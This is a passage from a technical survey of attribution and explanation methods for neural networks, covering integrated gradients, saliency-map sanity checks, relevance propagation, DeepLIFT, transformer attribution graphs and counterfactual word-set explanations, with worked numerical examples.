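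Occlusion measures the effect of a large change, which is closer to what most people mean when they say that part of an image matters. It also takes much more computation than a gradient. If a square 35 pixels wide moves one pixel at a time across an image of 224 × 224 pixels, it has 36,100 positions, and the network must run once for each. The result also depends on the size of the square. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes between 10 × 10 and 90 × 90, and found 35 × 35 to be a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. No size solves the problem of redundant reasons. If a photograph shows two Pomeranians far apart, covering either face may change the network's output very little.

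### Flat regions and integrated gradients

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. They often produce flat regions, where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is saturation, as with the applicant whose repayment was nearly certain.

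Their remedy is to add up the gradients on the way to the instance. It starts at a baseline x′ and moves along a straight line to x, passing through the points x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. When α grows by a tiny amount dα, the output F changes by

$$dF=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with one term per feature. Adding up feature i's terms along the whole path gives its integrated gradient:

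$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The changes along the path add up to the total change, so the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the example, the function has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the function's total increase.

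The saturated applicant, who earned $70,000 and owed $10,000, had a 0.993 probability of repaying. For the average applicant it is 0.119. Between the two, her higher income adds 4 points to the score and her lower debts add 3. At every point on the path, the two derivatives of the probability are 2 and −3 times the same number, so income gets 4/7 of the rise in probability and debts get 3/7. A baseline of no income and no debts gives different results:

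| Baseline | Probability at baseline | Income | Debts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.119 | +0.50 | +0.37 | 0.87 |
| No income, no debts | 0.002 | +1.26 | −0.27 | 0.99 |

Income no longer has an attribution near zero. But debts still count in her favour with one baseline and against her with the other, as they did in the earlier decompositions of a linear score.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. They note that random noise would also qualify, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. A black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so the formula gives it zero attribution even if the network recognizes a panda by its black patches.

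In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is too far from the value that completeness requires, more points are needed. Estimating Shapley values by sampling is much slower, since adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time in a single random order already takes 10,000 runs of the network.

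The straight line is one of many possible paths. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer it because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features with identical roles and values. An average over several paths can also do this, and the Shapley value with a single baseline is such an average. The two methods give different results for min(x₁, x₂) when the baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole output of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers had found counterexamples to their other uniqueness claims, and prove that other sets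 of axioms do single out integrated gradients.

The most convincing application was to a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although their neighbours differed. Sundararajan and colleagues investigated and found that a flaw in the network's design made it treat all atoms of one type with the same number and kinds of bonds alike. Anyone could verify this flaw without trusting the attributions. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they require, the attributions similarly showed that the name "Charles" triggered the answer type "yes or no".

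### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. To reduce this scatter, Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and average the maps. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging gradients over a small box. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The same method works for integrated gradients and other maps. Smilkov and colleagues report that averaging makes the maps visually more coherent, and that training the network on noisy images helps further. But the noise can push pixels outside the range of valid values. For example, a completely white pixel becomes brighter than white in half of the noisy copies.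 *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the remaining noise in the maps to such copies.

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer consists of feature maps $A^k$, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in a coarse grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of a feature map and uses the average as the map's weight:

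$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

For example, suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the responses are 4 and 1, the result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The weights help with the lettering on the car, because a strong response counts for little if the score hardly depends on it. However, the map is less detailed than the image. If the grid has 14 × 14 positions and the image 224 × 224 pixels, each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

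### Maps of untrained networks

By 2018, researchers had many such methods and often chose among them by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some saliency maps without using a classifier.

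In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the first layer. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. The largest network was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and in a variant they randomized only one layer at a time. They compared the maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity.

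The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero wherever they pass back through a ReLU, which gives much sharper pictures. Its map of a bird hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by Grad-CAM's, also hardly changed.

For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high and the bird was still visible. This happens because each attribution contains the factor $x_i-x_i'$, which does not depend on the weights. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, a black baseline gives every background pixel an attribution of exactly zero, so the digit's outline remains however the weights are randomized.

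In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again changed. The guided maps changed visibly too, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

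Adebayo and colleagues trace the edges in saliency maps to the architecture, using a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter everywhere, passes the responses through ReLUs and adds them up. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, such as the sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and so does the gradient, whatever numbers the filter contains.

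They conclude that a map that ignores a network's weights cannot help anyone debug the network, and that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them. The second conclusion also applies to Smilkov and colleagues' claim that SmoothGrad makes maps more coherent, because coherence may make a map easier to read but is not evidence that the map is right.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly objected that an early version of the first test ignored signs. Integrated gradients pass the test when it keeps the signs. The later paper reports both versions, and which one matters depends on how people display the maps. Many displays show only absolute values, and those remain misleading.

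Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps for trained and random networks to the choice of task. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should mark the digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, correct maps for the two networks will look alike, and their similarity is not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object in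 both tasks, but its maps for random networks marked everything.

Guided maps therefore depend on the weights in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example images rather than measurements over a whole test set, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the model. These examples do not make the method suitable for checking an ordinary image classifier. A guided map of a single centred bird may well be correct, but if an untrained network gives the same map, an engineer cannot use it to find out whether training worked.

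Other repetitions of the test also found that results vary. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to the weights. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

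*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Two maps of noise have nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise gets the best possible score while explaining nothing. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives gradient maps an unfair advantage.

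They add that randomizing the upper layers should leave part of a correct map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either. Strong responses also tend to remain important. If one group of units responds at least ten times as strongly as an equally large group, Binder and colleagues' formula implies at most about a 3% chance that the weaker group will contribute more to a unit in the next layer when the weights are random. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, the output itself may hardly change. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

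They also tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the 30 highest-rated regions in each map and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, clearly did better than plain and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomization. The new ranking is not decisive either, because most of the researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation and, as they admit, blurring produces unnatural images.

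The argument about the lower layers explains the maps' similarity only while those layers keep their learned weights. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, the guided map of the bird still looked the same after the last step, when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that maps should respond to a change in the model, but they recommend using the test only to check whether a map changes at all.

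Developers still use the test as evidence for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) that produces its own saliency maps. Randomizing the weights changed these maps greatly, which the paper takes as evidence that the model really uses the salient regions. The test doesn't show this, because a map of random noise would also have changed.

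### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem that affects even gradients that pass the randomization tests. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

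$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}}=P_c$$

But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Suppose the cat score is 2x₁ and the dog score is x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels. If an engineer adds 10x₃ to both scores, a third pixel, x₃, becomes by far the most salient for both classes, although it has no effect on any probability. A company could use this method to give its classifier whatever saliency maps it likes without changing any decisions.

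This manipulation works because Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the score rather than the probability. Adding g to every score doesn't change the gradient of the probability or of the difference between two scores, because g cancels. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients of the loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, can also be manipulated. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

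Since gradients could be arbitrary, it is unclear why those of ordinary networks so often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores also describe, roughly, how common different images are within each class. The gradient of the cat score would then show how to make the image more typical of cats, which need not be what separates cats from dogs in the network's decision. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An ordinary network reached 78.0% accuracy. A network encouraged to describe the distribution of images better reached 72.2%, one encouraged to describe it worse reached 74.9%, and one trained with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.6%.

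They then replaced the pixels that each map rated least important with the image's average colour and checked how well the network still classified the images. As predicted, maps from the network that described the images better did well in this test, and maps from the one that described them worse did badly. Maps from the network with the gradient penalty also did well, although nobody had trained it to describe images.

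A second experiment used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels of the ordinary network's input to replace. Maps from the better describer and from the network with the gradient penalty were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that were unnecessary to it. Success in this kind of test therefore does not show that a map reflects the particular network it came from.

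## Passing the output back through a neural network

A neural network computes its output layer by layer, so one can also divide the output among the features layer by layer, starting from the end. Bach and colleagues call this layer-wise relevance propagation. Each neuron receives a share of the output, its relevance, and passes it on to the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to what they contributed. The relevances of the pixels should then add up to the output, whereas the entries of a gradient generally do not. Will Landecker and colleagues had published a similar method, contribution propagation, in 2013.

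### Rules for dividing relevance

A neuron j multiplies each activation $a_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$, the bias, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU to the sum $z_j$. Under the basic rule, each lower neuron's share of the relevance $R_j$ matches its share of that sum:

$$z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

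The bias receives the share $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance. If we count the biases' shares, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which Bach and colleagues call conservation.

Consider a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2+1),\quad f=2h_1-h_2$$

For the inputs (1, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output is 5. Of this output, h₁ contributed 6 and h₂ contributed −1, so these are their relevances. The inputs of h₁ are 1 and 2, so x₁ gets a third of the 6 and x₂ gets two thirds. The sum inside h₂ consists of 2 from x₁, −2 from x₂ and 1 from the bias:

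| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Bias | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The second input gets positive relevance from h₂ because it lowers h₂, which counts against the output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, since it then divides by a number close to zero. Bach and colleagues propose two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two parts by α and β, which must add up to 1:

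$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is $a_iw_{ij}$, and the signs + and − mark the positive and negative parts. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute +100 and −99, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Input contributing +100 | Input contributing −99 | Lost |
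|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bach and colleagues found that, on photographs, a small ε gave the most detailed maps and the most negative relevance, while a large ε gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. Conservation does not determine which rule is right. In the small network, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 leaves out h₂ and assigns 1.67 to x₁ and 3.33 to x₂. These values also add up to 5, but x₁ now accounts for a third of the output instead of none.

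### Gradient times input

Bach and colleagues stressed that their method needs no derivatives and works even where a neuron's activation function has none. But for ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. The gradient of the small network at (1, 2) is (0, 3), so the products are 0 and 6, the same as the relevances above. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) prove in *Not Just A Black Box* that the two methods always agree when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the denominators include the biases.

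The proof works backwards from the output. It shows that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is true of the output itself, where the derivative is 1. Now suppose it is true of every neuron j in some layer. If neuron j is active, the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so $a_j=z_j$ and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=a_i\,w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

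If neuron j is inactive, its activation is zero, so it passes on no relevance, and no gradient flows through it either. Summing over all j gives $a_i$ times the derivative from the chain rule, so the statement also holds for the layer below.

The epsilon and alpha-beta rules break the equality because their denominators no longer cancel. Smooth activation functions break it too. For a tanh neuron with a sum of 1, the activation is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42. The basic rule then multiplies the input by a modified gradient that uses 0.76 instead of 0.42.

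Where the equality holds, relevance propagation has the weaknesses of the gradient. It also has a hidden baseline of zero, since gradient times input estimates how much setting each input to zero would change the output. For a photograph, zero may mean black or average grey, depending on how the engineers scaled the pixels.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The gradient can justify the basic rule, but not the rules that depart from it. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues proposed a justification for those rules in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. An ordinary Taylor decomposition needs a root point, a nearby input for which the output is zero, which can be hard to find for a deep network. Their method instead decomposes the relevance of one neuron at a time as a function of the layer below, where roots are easy to calculate.

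For h₁ in the small network, every point with x₁ + x₂ = 0 is a root. The root nearest to (1, 2) is (−0.5, 0.5), which divides the activation of 3 into 1.5 for each input. Choosing the nearest root leads to the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If inputs cannot be negative, as with ReLU outputs, the method can use the root (0, 0) instead, which gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. This choice leads to the z⁺ rule, which uses only positive contributions and is the same as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

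Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on a network with one hidden layer, which had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Its relevances added up to the output, as the theory predicts, and lay mostly on the target digit. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. For deeper networks, the theory also assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a positive constant.

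In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) criticise how the method chooses its roots, the reference points for its Taylor expansions. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. They then calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. Under a rule that favours positive weights, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for the two to lie in the same region. In 13.9% of cases, the output was the same at the root as at the input, so there was no difference to explain. Results from one untrained network don't establish how often these problems occur in practice, but they do refute a general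 guarantee that the roots are suitable.

Sixt and Landgraf also prove that if the roots stay fixed within each region, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, so going layer by layer gains nothing. If the roots may vary with the input, they prove that the roots can be chosen to produce any explanation at all.

The z⁺ rule has a more practical defect, which Leon Sixt and colleagues had found in 2020. When every share is positive, each layer mixes the relevance, and after several layers it hardly matters where the relevance started. Suppose each of two neurons passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left side holds 60% after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left side holds 49.6% after three layers, so the two maps are nearly identical.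 In a test with pictures of simple shapes and questions about them, Sixt and Landgraf found that the maps for the correct answer, a wrong answer and a different question looked the same. Users can reduce the problem by combining rules, for example the z⁺ rule for convolutional layers and the basic rule for the layers above them. The maps then change with the class, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that the later convolutional layers still have little effect on them.

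### DeepLIFT and the reference input

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the baseline explicit. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on a reference input as well as on the instance and records how far each neuron's activation moves between the two. It then divides the difference in the output, instead of the output itself. For an activation function, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of differences:

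$$m=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}=\frac{g(x)-g(x^0)}{x-x^0}$$

where $x^0$ is the neuron's input in the reference run. These multipliers combine through the layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, so a single backward pass is enough.

One way to write "1 OR 1" as a network is y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), the ReLU is inactive, so the gradient is zero and the basic relevance rule assigns the whole output to the bias. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each input gets half of the network's output. Integrated gradients give the same result here but take more computation.

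DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in the scores it assigns when an input crosses a threshold. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0.1 when its input is 10.1. Gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias, but it would assign zero to both if the input were 9.9. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input.

For the earlier network with an output of 5, DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) again assigns 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, since both ReLUs behave linearly between the reference and the input. These sum to 6, the difference between the output of 5 and the reference output of −1. With a reference of (0, 3), where the output is 6, DeepLIFT assigns +1.33 to x₁ and −2.33 to x₂. These sum to the true difference of −1, whereas multiplying the gradient by the change in each input gives 0 and −3. When there is no obvious single reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest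 averaging over several.

The Rescale rule can still give a relevant feature no credit. For min(x₁, x₂), it credits only the smaller input, as integrated gradients do. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and matches the Shapley values in this example.

An early test used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. The network had to recognize those containing both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the published example, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. Because the correct answer was known in advance, this is better evidence than a plausible map of a photograph, but one sequence does not show how often either method succeeds.

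### Flipping pixels and finding the copyright tag

Bach and colleagues tested their relevance maps by changing pixels and running the network again. In this pixel-flipping test, they multiplied pixel values by −1, which turns black into white and white into black. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLUs each and recognized 99.2% of handwritten digits. Its score for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

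Some of the most relevant pixels in images of the digit three were blank, because the empty space on the left of a three is evidence that it is not an eight. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels turned threes into eights. Bach and colleagues therefore chose not to judge maps by how well they cover the object, since a correct map may mark places where something is absent.

However, the test favours the method it was designed to check. Flipping a pixel changes its value from x to −x, so the fall in output predicted from the gradient is 2x times the derivative. This is twice the pixel's relevance under the basic rule, which the researchers used for this network, so ranking pixels by relevance is the same as ranking them by predicted fall. The experiment does show that the ranking stays useful when many pixels change at once, but gradient times input would have done equally well. Flipping also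 creates unnatural images, though this matters less here because the researchers trained the network on digits with random black and white specks.

Relevance maps have also revealed a mistake that nobody had planted in the data as a test. In 2016, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of horse classifier, which uses statistics of small patches of a photograph. Much of the relevance lay on a copyright tag at the edge of the picture, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the data set. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that the classifier no longer recognized a horse when they removed the tag and mistook a car for a horse when they added one.

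Their title refers to Hans, a horse that had apparently learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that examination showed Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. The copyright tag had gone unnoticed because the test photographs also contained it, so the classifier's accuracy looked fine. Removing and adding the tag confirmed the explanation without relying on the map, which makes this stronger evidence for relevance propagation than pixel flipping on digits. However, a person still had to recognize that the tag was unrelated to horses.

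### Relevance rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers update each token with a weighted sum of information from other tokens, and calculate the weights from the tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation of relevance propagation to transformers, traced relevance back to the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, rather than all the way to the tokens. It did this to measure how much each head mattered.

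Two operations in a transformer can stop gradient-times-input attributions from summing to the output. One is multiplication, as when an attention weight $a$ multiplies a value $v$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $v$, and the gradient with respect to $v$ is $a$, so each factor receives the full product $av$ and the total is twice the output. The other is normalization, which divides a token's numbers by their overall size. For example, $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ equals 0.6 at (3, 4), but gradient times input gives +0.384 to $x_1$ and −0.384 to $x_2$, which sum to zero. The sum is zero for any differentiable function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number.

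In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the attention weights and the denominators as constants. In the example, x₁ then gets all of the 0.6. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied these rules only within the attention blocks and left out the ordinary layers between them. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also passes relevance through the attention weights, giving each factor of a product half of the relevance. They report that its explanations were more faithful than those of competing methods on several language models and vision transformers.

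Giving each factor half makes the relevance scores depend on how a program groups a multiplication, even though the function is the same. If it computes abc as (ab)c, then c gets half of the relevance and a gets a quarter, whereas computing a(bc) reverses their shares. Relevance rules may also disagree with the effect of removing a token, which is the subject of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies another gap, the failure to attribute relevance to the positions of tokens in the text.

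Recent work has made the rules easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches them to the elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients, so a new architecture does not need new layer rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) follows AttnLRP and computes relevance in one backward pass as the input times a modified gradient. It applies this to forecasting and ranks the inputs by their average absolute relevance over many cases. The paper treats this average as a substitute for the average squared gradient, but the two can rank inputs differently because only the gradient depends on the units in which each input is measured.

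Researchers also use relevance to find which internal parts of a language model produce an answer. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one part's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation.

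It compares both estimates with activation patching in eight models, from small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia to a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters. In each of the 100 test prompts, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. RelP followed the true effects more closely, especially for the outputs of the ordinary layers and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. This directly measures faithfulness to interventions, but for only one narrow task.

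### Attribution graphs

A list of relevant tokens does not show the intermediate steps of a computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps for a single output of a language model. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, so the Anthropic researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers. The transcoder uses learned features, only a few of which are active at a time and many of which correspond to a concept people can recognize.

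For one prompt, they then hold the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their actual values. What remains between the learned features is linear, so the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths from s to t. This is again gradient times input, with the troublesome operations frozen. The effects that arrive at a feature add up to its input, as in relevance propagation. Together they form an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the learned features to the output.

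In one example, an 18-layer model completed the acronym of a made-up organization, the "National Digital Analytics Group", by adding "DAG" after the letter N. The graph showed three main paths, which ran from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to features that promote "DAG".

The features reproduce the model only in part. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of the prompts. Easy cases did not inflate this figure, because they had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For each graph, they add error terms that restore the original output exactly. This match is not evidence that the graph is faithful, because it holds by construction, and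 the graph does not explain where the error terms come from.

A better test is to change a learned feature inside the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. They also remove most of each graph to make it readable, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Even then, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets other researchers produce such graphs for models with publicly available weights.

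Freezing the attention weights makes the method linear, but the resulting graph shows only what information moved from one token to another, not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say this is probably because it acted mainly through the attention weights. A graph can therefore omit the main reason for a decision that depends on which earlier words the model attends to.

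## The smallest change that reverses a decision

Companies that advertise online pay to keep their advertisements off pornographic pages, and a classifier can screen the pages by their words. For an owner who may ask why a page was blocked, Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, provide a short list of words. If all of them had been missing, the classifier would have let the page through. This is a counterfactual explanation, a change to the instance that would have altered the decision when no smaller part of that change would have been enough. An attribution would give a number for every word on the page, without showing which words together were enough to get it blocked. An earlier version of the method appeared in their working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011).

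### Minimal sets of words

Let D be a document, W the set of words in it and C the classifier. A set of words E from W explains the label of D if

$$C(D\setminus E)\neq C(D)\quad\text{and}\quad C(D\setminus E')=C(D)\ \text{ for every }E'\subsetneq E$$

Removing a word means deleting all its occurrences, which sets the corresponding feature to zero. Choosing a baseline is easier here than for incomes or pixels, because most documents lack most words.

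Suppose a linear classifier blocks pages that score above zero. Its bias is −1.2, and a page contains three words with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the page scores 0.8:

| Words removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Block |
| First | −0.2 | Allow |
| Second | 0.2 | Block |
| Third | 0.4 | Block |
| Second and third | −0.2 | Allow |

The decision has two explanations. One is the first word, and the other is the second and third words together. Neither can be shortened, although they differ in length and share no words. Removing all three words would also unblock the page, but this set is not an explanation because removing either of the smaller sets is enough.

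The definition also handles cases where either of two values is enough to produce the decision. For "1 OR 1", the leave-one-out method finds no reason, because changing one value leaves the result the same. Under this definition, the explanation is the set of both values.

Martens and Provost explain only why a document belongs to a class of interest, such as "adult". A document outside this class usually contains none of the word combinations that would have put it there, and there are too many of these to list usefully.

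### Searching for the words

A page with 100 different words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million sets of five, so trying every set is rarely practical. Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, tries the most promising sets first:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. If the label changes, record the word as an explanation. Otherwise, store it with the new score.
2. Take the stored set whose removal lowered the score most, and extend it by each of the other words in turn.
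3. Discard any extended set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Run the classifier without the words in each remaining set, record or store the set as before, and return to step 2.

In the example, the first step finds that the first word is an explanation by itself and stores the other two words. The second word lowered the score more than the third, so the algorithm extends the second. Adding the first word to it would include an explanation already found, but adding the third gives the other explanation.

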